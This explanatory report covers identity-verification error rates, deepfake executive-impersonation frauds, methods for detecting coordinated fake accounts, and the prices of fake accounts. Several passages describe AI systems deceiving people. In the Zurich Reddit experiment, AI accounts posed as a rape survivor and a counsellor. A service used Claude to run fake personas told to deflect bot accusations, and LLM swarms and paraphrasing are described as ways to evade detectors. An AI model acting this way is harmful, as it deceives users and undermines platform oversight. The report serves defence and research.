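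NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set maximum error rates for each of these checks when people enrol for US government services. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products for the same tasks against its own targets. Biometric Update reported the results for documents in *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, for face matching in *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, and for liveness in *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

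| Check | NIST's limit on errors | Results of the government tests |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document genuine? | Accepts up to 10% of forgeries, rejects up to 10% of genuine documents | One of 7 systems met the security target, another met the usability target, none met both |
| Does the face match the photo? | Accepts up to 1 in 10,000 wrong faces, rejects up to 1 in 100 right ones | 10 of 16 systems met the minimum, 5 met the stricter goals |
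| Is a live person present? | Accepts fewer than 7% of attacks | The best of 18 systems accepted no attacks |

The other liveness systems varied widely. In an earlier round, four systems stopped every attack and the median system let through only 2% of the printed photos and screens that testers held up to it, but one let through 88% (Biometric Update). A bank that buys a product without seeing independent results could get one that stops every attack or one that misses most of them.

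Document checks are the weakest part, and an attacker can make them the only real obstacle. Someone who puts their own photo on a forged licence in another person's name will pass the liveness test, because a real person is in front of the camera, and the face comparison, because the photo is theirs. If 10% of forgeries are accepted, which is NIST's limit, seven independent attempts give a 52% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.9⁷). Limiting attempts therefore matters as much as it does at a login page. NIST recommends recognising devices used for repeated applications, and allows services to compare a new applicant's face with those of existing customers to find anyone already enrolled under another name.

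Stolen data makes the forgery more convincing, since the name, address and date of birth will match official records. Employers are affected as well as banks. SecurityWeek reports that US prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme in which workers used stolen identities and AI-generated credentials to get remote jobs at American companies. The scheme allegedly earned at least $88 million in six years.

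### Fakes that never pass in front of a camera

In a presentation attack, the attacker holds a photo, a mask or another screen up to the camera. An injection attack skips the camera and feeds fake video into the data sent to the bank, for instance with software that poses as a camera. The government's liveness tests covered presentation attacks, so a perfect score on them is little evidence that a system can stop injection attacks. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, notes that a separate European standard, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection tests.

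Injection is hard to prevent because the phone belongs to the attacker, who can modify it and study the bank's app. NIST says every kind of remote enrolment is vulnerable to some degree, including video calls with a trained agent. It requires services to look for virtual cameras, emulated phones and phones with their built-in restrictions removed. They must also examine every image and video for signs of forgery, test how often their software gets this wrong, and send the material over protected channels. Agents on video calls must make random requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. NIST accepts that these measures will not stop every attack.

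The forgery check relies on deepfake detectors, which do well on the kinds of fake they were trained on and much worse on others. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing scores 50%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of fakes shared on social media. A drop of that size leaves even a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. The paper also reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on the benchmark, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) adds that the commercial results were well below what the vendors advertised.

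Detectors have done no better in newer tests. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), published in November, tested existing detectors on talking-head videos, with clips paired by identity. Their AUCs ranged from 39% to 58%. Results were just as poor for people whom the detectors had seen in training, so a bank couldn't expect to solve the problem by training a detector on its own customers. One detector, Xception, classified 80% of one set correctly with an AUC of only 52%. That can happen when most of the clips belong to one class and the detector nearly always gives that answer, so buyers have good reason to distrust a vendor who quotes only accuracy.

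*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent progress in deepfake detection comes from shortcuts. A detector may learn a quirk of the fakes in its training set, such as how the files were compressed, that is missing from the next generator's output. Attackers can also run any open-source detector on their own computers and adjust a fake until it passes, as they do with spam filters.

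If fake applications are as rare as scam payments, even a fairly accurate detector will flag mostly honest people. It can still be useful alongside other signals, such as the age of the phone number and the history of the device.

### Three payments that a familiar face or voice approved

The best-known deepfake payment case happened at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, and came to light in January 2024. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, describes it without naming the company. An employee received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK, inviting him to a video conference about confidential transactions. He had doubts, but the call persuaded him. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone else on the call was an impersonation. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200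 million, or $25.6 million (Fortune, 2024).

The fraudsters used modest technology. They had made the video beforehand from public recordings, so nobody on screen could answer a question. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. According to Dezeen, the employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with head office. Checking with head office before the first transfer would have prevented the loss.

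Two years later, fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026 its chairman received a WhatsApp message in the name of the group's chief executive, asking for urgent transfers abroad. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the request seemed plausible because the message said technical problems kept the parent company from acting itself, and the sum was normal for such a deal. A caller using the name of a well-known lawyer then confirmed the request. The chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice, but it was apparently an AI copy. Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm gave the account details.

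Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly and alerted banks abroad, which shows the value of the holds and freezes that banks use against ordinary scams. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that roughly €53 million was recovered and about €36 million is still missing. The figures come from unnamed sources and leave about €6 million unexplained.

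An American indictment from November describes nearly the same method as in the Fideuram case, but on a larger scale. Prosecutors accuse three people of stealing about $129 million and targeting thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The gang allegedly emailed an employee while posing as the chief executive, then followed up with a call using an AI-generated voice and sometimes an AI-generated face. The "chief executive" told the employee to contact a lawyer, whom the gang also impersonated. One defendant allegedly used a handwritten script to play the lawyer. If the allegations are true, the fraudsters in both cases supplied what felt to the victim like independent confirmation.

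### Rules that don't depend on spotting the fake

Companies could train staff to recognise fakes, but few seem to trust this. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) describes an American survey in which a quarter of financial institutions reported such incidents and confidence in employees' ability to identify AI scams was low. Even well-trained staff will miss some fakes if attackers try enough companies. If a gang approaches 2,000 companies and staff recognise the fake 99% of the time, twenty companies still pay, and one of those may be a case like Fideuram.

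Hong Kong's police have advised people to ask a caller to turn their head and to watch for distortions. This test would have exposed the recorded Arup video at once, but it is no use on a voice call and will become less reliable as software for altering live video improves. A rule about how to confirm a payment will stay useful for longer, because it doesn't require anyone to spot a fake.

The most useful rule is the call-back, a form of out-of-band confirmation, which means checking a request through a channel the requester did not supply. The employee ends the call, looks up the executive's number in the company's own directory and rings it. Even a perfect copy of the executive's voice doesn't help the attacker, because the real executive answers. The attacker would instead have to take over the phone number, change the directory or bribe someone. The rule fails if the employee uses a number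 from a suspicious email or accepts an incoming call as confirmation, as happened at Fideuram.

Call-backs for large payments take little staff time. A company that pays 200 new or changed accounts a year and spends ten minutes on each call-back would need about 33 hours a year.

Two-person approval prevents any single employee from releasing a large payment, but it protects against one person's mistake only if the second person checks the request independently. At Fideuram, the chairman asked the finance director to make the transfers, so at least two people took part. But confirming that the order came from the chairman would have shown the finance director only that the chairman believed the request was genuine. The second approver should make the call-back, without relying on the first person's account.

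Agreed code words suit families and small teams, who may have no directory or finance department. Hong Kong's investor education body, IFEC (2025), passes on police advice to use a secret word and to verify transfers through several channels. A code word works while it stays secret, so people shouldn't email it or say it to a caller who asks for it. A question that only the real person should be able to answer can serve the same purpose, though attackers can prepare if the answer is online. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) cites a case at the carmaker Ferrari in which such a question exposed a deepfake caller.

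All these rules are vulnerable to social pressure. The messages in these cases called for secrecy or speed, and they appeared to come from people employees don't like to contradict. A rule that the chief executive can waive gives no protection against someone impersonating the chief executive. Senior staff therefore have to follow the rules themselves and make clear that nobody will get into trouble for calling back to check.

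The evidence for these procedures is still limited. The cases show where a call-back would have exposed the deception, but not how often companies with such rules avoid losses. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes a similar criticism of detector benchmarks, which measure how well detectors classify media and not whether anyone prevented an attack. A fair test would send simulated fraud attempts to companies with and without the rules and compare how many payments each group made.

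### Digital identity wallets

A digital identity wallet would use cryptographic signatures at enrolment, much as passkeys do at login. A government or another trusted issuer checks a person once and puts a signed credential in an app on their phone. When a bank asks for proof of identity, the app presents the credential and signs a fresh challenge to show that it holds the matching key. The bank checks both signatures instead of judging whether a photograph of a plastic card looks right, and an image generator can't produce the issuer's signature. The chips in modern passports already contain signed data, but a bank benefits only if its app reads the chip.

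NIST added user-controlled wallets to its latest guidelines. A 2024 European Union regulation requires member states to offer their citizens one, with a target date around the end of 2026. The FIDO Alliance also plans a certification profile for digital credentials (*Passkey champions to develop certification profile as focus turns to digital credentials*).

Wallets still depend on secure enrolment, because the issuer has to check the person the first time. If it does so remotely, with a card and a selfie, an attacker who gets past that check receives a genuine credential that banks will accept. Issuing in person is safer but slower. Wallets also need a recovery process for lost phones, which has the same weaknesses as recovery elsewhere. A fraudster can also trick someone into presenting their own wallet. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of an attacker who poses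 as a potential employer to obtain a person's identity documents.

### What stricter checks cost honest people

A well-designed digital identity wallet can improve privacy by letting a person prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or address, whereas a photographed licence reveals everything printed on it. But if proving identity takes one tap, many more sites may demand it, including some that people now use anonymously. If the credential's issuer learns each time someone uses it, the issuer can also build a record of where they bank, shop and read.

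Face checks carry a different risk, because a person can't replace their face after a leak. NIST requires services to get explicit consent, publish how long they keep biometric data and have a process for deleting it. It also requires that error rates for any group defined by sex, age or skin tone be at most 25% worse than for the whole population. For example, if the software wrongly rejects 0.6% of people overall, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of older people.

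The larger problem is that identity checks exclude honest people. A system exactly at NIST's limits would reject 10% of genuine documents and 1% of correct faces. If those errors were independent, about 10.9% of honest applicants would fail at the first attempt, not counting anyone the liveness test rejected. Others can't start the check because they lack a smartphone, a bank account or a valid identity document. NIST lists homeless people, people with disabilities and victims of natural disasters among those who may need help.

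For applicants who lack the standard evidence, NIST recommends trusted referees (trained staff who can consider other evidence) and references from people who know the applicant. These exceptions keep the system usable, but attackers will try to qualify for them. A referee who works by video call may face the same deepfakes as everyone else, with fewer documents to check them against. An appointment at a local office is safer for applicants who can get there.

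## How platforms detect coordinated fake accounts

Most social media platforms let people join without proof of identity, so they have to find fake accounts in other ways. An influence operation usually tries to make an opinion look popular, which takes many accounts. Accounts run by one operator tend to post the same links or images, or post at the same times, more often than independent users would, and platforms can search for these patterns.

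### Why platforms judge behaviour

Facebook popularised the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) in 2018 by removing several networks under that name. Its CIB policy covers covert or deceptive activity in which several Facebook or Instagram accounts or pages act together, according to *Hoodwinked* (2020) by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. ISD also criticised Facebook for leaving the policy unclear. Gleicher (2018), who led the team enforcing the policy, explained in a video how it differs from a rule against "fake news". Facebook's *Threat Report* records that by 2021 the company had used the policy to remove more than 150 foreign and domestic operations.

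François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, separates three things that can be wrong with a campaign. The actor may be hiding who they are, the behaviour may be deceptive, or the content may be harmful. One of these problems often occurs without another. Someone who repeats a false rumour they sincerely believe spreads harmful content without deceiving anyone about who is speaking. A hundred invented "local residents" who share a news story are deceptive even if the story is accurate.

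Rules about behaviour let a platform remove fake accounts without judging whether their posts are true. This also matters legally because, as Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* points out, much false content is protected speech in a democracy. A rule against AI-written text would affect many honest people who use a model to translate or tidy up their posts, and it would miss paid propagandists who write without one.

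### From shared links to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method for finding accounts that behave suspiciously alike:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a record of something accounts do. It could be the links they share, the images they post or the half-hour periods in which they are active.
2. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge, such as those with fewer than ten retweets.
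3. Represent each account as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each link or image. Popular items get less weight, because many unconnected people share them.
4. Compute the similarity between each pair of vectors.
5. Keep only the strongest ties, for example the top 0.5%.
6. Extract the clusters of accounts that the remaining ties connect.
7. Review the clusters by hand.

The usual measure in step 4 is cosine similarity. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

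similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Suppose one account shares links 1, 2 and 3, another shares links 2, 3 and 4, and each link has a weight of 1. The vectors are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), which overlap in two places, so the numerator is 2. Each vector has length √3, so the similarity is 2 / (√3 × √3) = 2/3. If links 2 and 3 were viral news stories with a weight of 0.2, the similarity would fall to about 0.07, and the pair would no longer stand out.

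Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria targeted by disinformation. They compared what 11,669 accounts had retweeted and found two notable clusters, one hostile to the organisation and one supportive. In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they compared images by their mix of colours, which also matched cropped or brightened copies. They found three clusters totalling 315 accounts, again on both sides.

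Looking for one trace rarely uncovers a whole operation. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets from operations that Twitter attributed to six groups of countries, together with tweets by ordinary users on the same topics. They built a network of accounts for each of five traces, then merged the networks, linking two accounts if they were linked in any of the five.

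| Operation | Accounts captured by shared retweets | By shared links | By similar text | By all five traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 94% | 44% | 73% | 97% |
| Russia | 59% | 94% | 90% | 97% |
| China | 58% | 77% | 32% | 84% |

A merged network also captures more ordinary users, so analysts still have to separate them from the operation's accounts. Luceri and colleagues did this better by keeping accounts that resembled many others than by keeping the strongest ties between pairs of accounts. Two friends with the same hobby can be extremely similar to each other, but an operation's accounts tend to be somewhat similar to dozens of others. This change raised precision by an average of 42 percentage points while finding about as many of the operation's accounts.

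### How well the method works in tests

Filtering by individual ties did poorly even after Luceri and colleagues tuned it using the correct account labels. Its average AUC was between 52% and 72%, depending on the behavioural trace, compared with 50% for random guessing. The network that merged the traces reached about 83%. A model trained on labelled accounts from all the operations found 70% of the operations' accounts, and 95% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the operations.

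That precision would be much lower on a whole platform. About 6% of the accounts in the data belonged to operations. If the test data had the same mix, the model wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% of ordinary users. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 24% if only one account in a thousand belonged to an operation.

The comparison may also have been too easy. The data included the full history of each of the operations' accounts but at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user. The Chinese set had about 2,700 tweets per operation account and 46 per ordinary user, and accounts that post more have more chances to look alike. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that randomly chosen comparison users inflate test results in general, and recommends using real people who post as often as bots.

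New operations are harder to recognise than known ones. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier on the daily activity of ten operations and four genuine communities. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful items found and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98 on later activity by the operations it had trained on. The score fell to 0.71 on new operations, mainly because the classifier raised more false alarms.

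Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, asked when an operation can be found at all. They gave each pair of accounts a score for how closely its actions coincide in time, scaled so that independent pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Let *k* be the number of coordinated accounts, *n* the number of accounts searched and *μ* the average score of the coordinated pairs. For fairly small groups, the best fast method they consider works only if:

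*μ* > √*n* / (*k* − 1)

With 101 coordinated accounts among 10,000, the average score has to exceed 1. With only 11 coordinated accounts, it has to exceed 10, which is also the threshold for 101 accounts among a million. Investigators can therefore make detection much easier by first narrowing the search to one topic or community, while operators can make it harder by using fewer accounts.

The formula assumes the analyst knows what independent behaviour looks like, which is hard to define. Even unconnected people in one country are awake at the same hours, and many react to a big story at once. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions of chance on 26 known operations, with seven types of action in each. The share of cases that counted as easy to detect ranged from 36% to 84% depending on the definition.

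The best result for a single type of action was a median F1 of 0.62, for accounts reposting the same posts. Earlier methods reached at most 0.39 on the same operations, although the test conditions differed somewhat. The software was also given the number of accounts to look for, which a platform doesn't know.

More worrying for everyday use, they found unusually dense clusters almost everywhere. In ten cases, under one definition of chance, the signal was too weak for any method to find the operation reliably. The software still returned a significantly dense cluster in all ten, but none of these clusters matched the operation better than a random selection of accounts would have. A tight cluster on a network diagram is therefore weak evidence by itself.

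Most of these tests also treat Twitter's removals as the correct answer, though Twitter never fully explained how it identified the accounts. A detector can therefore score well by finding the kind of operation Twitter was already good at finding. Iannucci and colleagues saw a sign of this when the crudest definitions of chance separated the operations best, which suggests that the labelled accounts made little effort to copy the timing of ordinary users.

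### Fans, activists and members of Congress

Genuine users also coordinate their posts. In tweets from around the time of the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day. The largest cluster on the day they show had 404 accounts, all using Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. Another pair of accounts had shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group.

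The software correctly linked the gun control campaigners, who were coordinated, but it couldn't tell whether they were real people who had chosen to take part. Share buttons on news sites cause similar mistakes because they fill in the same text for every reader. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) adds viral trends, memes and shared identity as innocent reasons for people to act alike.

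Vargas and colleagues deliberately tested legitimate groups whose posts can look coordinated. These included members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, whose staff may schedule posts in advance, and a community of academics who promote the same conferences and papers. The researchers expect fans of a sports team to behave much like the academics. A platform that suspended every tight cluster would silence many of these people, so someone has to read the posts and check who is behind them before the platform removes any account.

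### Signals that only the platform has

Outside researchers mostly see posts, but a platform also sees which device and network address each account uses, when and how its owner registered it, and who pays for its advertisements. Better-written posts don't hide these signals, whichever model wrote them. For example, two hundred accounts that never post the same link may still log in from the same three phones. They may also have registered within an hour of each other, with email addresses that follow one pattern.

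Operators of fake accounts try to hide who and where they are. In July 2018, Facebook removed eight pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts that had targeted American users (Facebook, 2018). The operators had concealed their location with virtual private networks and internet phone services, and had paid others to place their advertisements. But an account that Facebook had already linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency had been an administrator of one of the pages for seven minutes. An outsider reading the page could not have known that. Even with this information, Facebook did not say who was responsible for the network.

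These signals also produce false alarms. A family may share a tablet, a university may send thousands of students through a few network addresses, and a charity may have one person running several pages. Combining signals helps, as it does for banks. A shared address means little by itself, but it is much harder to explain when the accounts were also registered on the same day and keep identical working hours. Outsiders cannot easily judge how accurate such combinations are, because a platform that described its checks in detail would also tell operators what to avoid.

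### What language models change

Operators of fake accounts used to repeat themselves because good writers were expensive. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the old choice as one between cheap but repetitive bots and convincing but slow people. A language model can write each post differently and keep up a consistent character for months.

The most influential warning is a policy article in *Science*. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

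- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt to reactions as they happen
- need little human supervision
- can operate on several platforms.

Detectors look for accounts that are too similar for it to be a coincidence, so agents with different voices and posting rhythms are harder to detect. Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to look for coordination, with continuous monitoring and public audits, because this doesn't require anyone to judge what is true. They expect operators to respond by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. No detector will catch every operation, so the aim is to make operations more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

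*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) is partly a forecast, and actual operations may have only some of the five properties. It treats swarm-like behaviour as a matter of degree and includes operations that mix people with AI. These mixed operations may be the hardest to deal with, because if real supporters post messages written by a campaign's model, the platform has no fake accounts to remove.

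However, agents don't necessarily avoid looking alike. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 40 ordinary users and 10 operators, all played by language models. The operators had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version they knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to vote on a strategy.

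| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that came from other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of the posts reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the text written | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The agents coordinated almost as closely when they only knew who their teammates were as when they planned together, so whoever runs them doesn't need to write a script. But they also behaved in ways that detectors look for. Even when they didn't know their teammates, the posts they reshared were about two and a half times as similar as those reshared by ordinary agents. Nobody had told the agents to hide, and a fifth of the accounts belonged to the operation, so the experiment is weak evidence about how easily detectors could find a few careful agents among millions of people.

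Some operators hide their coordination. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted their posting intervals and copied the language of the communities they joined. It proposes looking for changes in an account's own behaviour. For example, an account that posted about football for two years and then started arguing about an election all day may have a new owner, even if it resembles no other account.

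### Five detectors against rewritten campaigns

The best available test of detectors against such campaigns comes from *TeleTwin*, by Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026). They collected every message that 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram published over six months in 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then added invented channels to a copy of this data, without posting anything on Telegram, so they knew which channels were fake.

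Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel in the style of a real channel. It also wrote one or four posts a day that pushed a fictional story, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor. The table shows the AUC of five detectors.

| What the detector compares | When the campaign is careless | After a simple change |
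|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% on copied posts | 36–53% if the model rewords each post |
| Shared links | 100% | About 50% without links |
| Timing | 95–97% if all post within five minutes | 42–54% if posts are spread over six hours |
| Similar wording | 86–93% on reworded stories with distinctive names | 74–80% on stories without such names |
| Similar meaning | 100% at four campaign posts a day | 87–94% at one a day, on stories without distinctive names |

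The first three detectors became useless after changes that had no downside for the operator. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues foresaw that operators would use a language model to paraphrase their messages, and hoped that shared hashtags would still expose them. Here, distinctive names helped expose the operator in a similar way, because the model had to repeat them however it worded the rest of a message.

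Comparing posts by meaning worked much better. The detector turned each post into a vector representing its meaning, so it could match a Russian post with its English equivalent. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those in two languages.

The high AUC for quieter campaigns is misleading. When each channel pushed the story once a day, on average at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious was fake. To catch 8 of the 10 fake channels in the hardest version of the campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels, or about 32. Its precision was therefore about 20%.

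In that test, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones, though some of the groups were small. Channels that relay content from the same agencies were most at risk of this error, because they resemble each other. Such errors would give a platform a political problem even if the software was not designed with any political aim.

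Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested the campaigns in a simulated Telegram where the same model wrote for the genuine channels. Every detector failed there. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to each other in meaning as the real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. Real users won't all write with one model, but the result suggests that detection will get harder as more people use models to write.

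The test used only public posts, but Telegram could also have checked devices and phone numbers. The fake channels' age, only two weeks, and their writing style could also have exposed them. In a separate check, a simple classifier distinguished the model's posts from genuine ones with an AUC of 96%. However, it was trained on text from the same model, and a platform wouldn't know which model an operator had downloaded or how they had modified it.

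### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit showed how little readers notice AI accounts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The models included the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

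Some accounts claimed experiences that made their arguments more credible. One posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a model to guess the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers' draft paper reported that no user had said they suspected AI had written the comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and informed the forum's members in April 2025. Many members were angry that nobody had asked for their consent.

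Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts itself, and the moderators reported that it had removed some before they published their list. This fits the idea that a platform's private signals can still expose fake accounts when the writing looks human, although Reddit didn't say which signals it had used.

A similarity network built from the comments would have shown few links between the accounts, because each account answered a different person on a different subject and none had to repeat or promote the others. An operator who wants to persuade people one at a time does not need most of the behaviour that detectors of coordinated inauthentic behaviour measure.

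### What exposed real operations

Posts from early AI-run networks often revealed that a model had written them. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found 1,140 accounts on Twitter by searching for phrases such as "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT produced when it refused a request. The operators had published the refusals without reading them. This search is less useful against open-weight models, because a model without safeguards rarely refuses.

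At least two influence operations have switched from OpenAI's models to open-weight models without safeguards. In 2024, researchers at Clemson University described a network of at least 686 X accounts that commented on American elections. The network moved from OpenAI's models to Dolphin, a version of Llama 3 without its safeguards. In September 2025, the security firm Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored models based on Llama 3. In 2024, when CopyCop still relied on OpenAI, some of its articles appeared with instructions to the model still in the text.

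With a closed model, the developer can sometimes see an operation that the platforms have missed. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake people on Facebook and X for several political clients. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each should like, share or ignore a post. The fake accounts had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm if anyone called them bots. Anthropic found the service by examining how customers used its model, and it could ban the customer accounts responsible. If the operator had run an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody outside would have seen those instructions.

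Many operators still do little to hide their coordination. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and looked for agents that shared an operator. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign of this, such as duplicate posts, matching activity times or names that differed only by a number. The largest group used 136 names to post the same code for creating a digital token 2,411 times. A simple search for copied text was enough to find it. The operations that get caught are probably the more careless ones, so known cases can't show how many better-run networks platforms have missed.

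## Raising the price of fake accounts and exposing operations

An influence operation that uses a language model to write its posts still needs accounts, followers or advertising to reach people, and enough time to do so before the platform steps in. The small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b costs $0.11 per million tokens, so 10,000 posts of 100 tokens each cost 11 cents, about as much as registering a single account with a British phone number. If distribution limits an operation more than writing does, defenders can hinder the operation by making distribution more expensive, without knowing which model wrote the text.

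*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) gave an early version of this argument. It divides the path from a model to its audience into four stages: building the model, getting access to it, spreading the content and forming beliefs. Platforms can act at the third stage, and the paper considers having them ask for proof that a person is behind each account.

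### What it costs to verify a fake account

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, get buyers past this check by receiving the code and passing it on. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by researchers at Cambridge, tracked the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and used four of the top ten at a time for their index. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, the average price gives more weight to offers with more verifications in stock.

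In the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account with a phone number cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. At those prices, a thousand accounts would cost nearly $5,000 with Japanese numbers and $100 with British ones.

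A working account can cost more than these prices suggest. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If buyers pay 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a verified account costs $1.24 with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of SIM. Many platforms block cheap virtual numbers, but a physical card from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's.

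The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. A comparison between countries can't prove this. Russia also requires identification to buy a SIM card, yet its verifications were the cheapest of the five, so enforcement probably matters as much as the rule. The price of the card may matter less, because a vendor can use one card on hundreds of platforms. A $10 card used for 200 verifications adds only 5 cents to each.

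A country's rules protect its users only if influence operations need phone numbers from that country. They usually don't on Facebook, where an account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers noticing. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see an account's phone number, including its country code. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. This suggests that influence operations buy local numbers when voters can see the country code, though the price data don't show who bought them.

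Governments have started to act against the vendors. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, but those based in Russia still sell numbers from other countries. The UK legislated against SIM farms in April 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, but the law was not yet in effect that December. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, timed new rules on scam messages to start alongside the ban.

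Police can also seize the equipment. In October 2025, officers in Latvia took 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active cards from a network that rented out phone numbers for opening fake accounts, as The Record reported. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* puts the total at 49 million accounts, or more than 1,200 for each card seized. The Cambridge study's data end before the raid, so they can't show whether it raised prices.

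Stricter phone checks also affect honest people. Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code is 0000*, studied free services that receive verification codes on disposable phone numbers. Some people use these services to protect their privacy when they open an account, and a platform that blocks the numbers stops them as well as the operators of fake accounts.

### How much purchased engagement survives

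The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, has been buying fake engagement since 2019 to see how much of it platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the 2025 test, in which researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts and spent €252 on followers, likes, comments, shares and views. About 30,000 accounts delivered more than 100,000 pieces of engagement.

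| Platform | Price of a fake account, in euro cents | Accounts removed after five weeks | Price per surviving account, in euro cents | Engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 71.5 | 96% | About 1,800 | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 | 43% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 | 100% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 | 56% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 | 84% |
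| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 | 68% or 83% |

The price per surviving account is the purchase price divided by the share of accounts that survived. It is only a rough guide, because the accounts on sale may differ from those that delivered the engagement. TikTok has two engagement figures because the researchers' text and table give different numbers.

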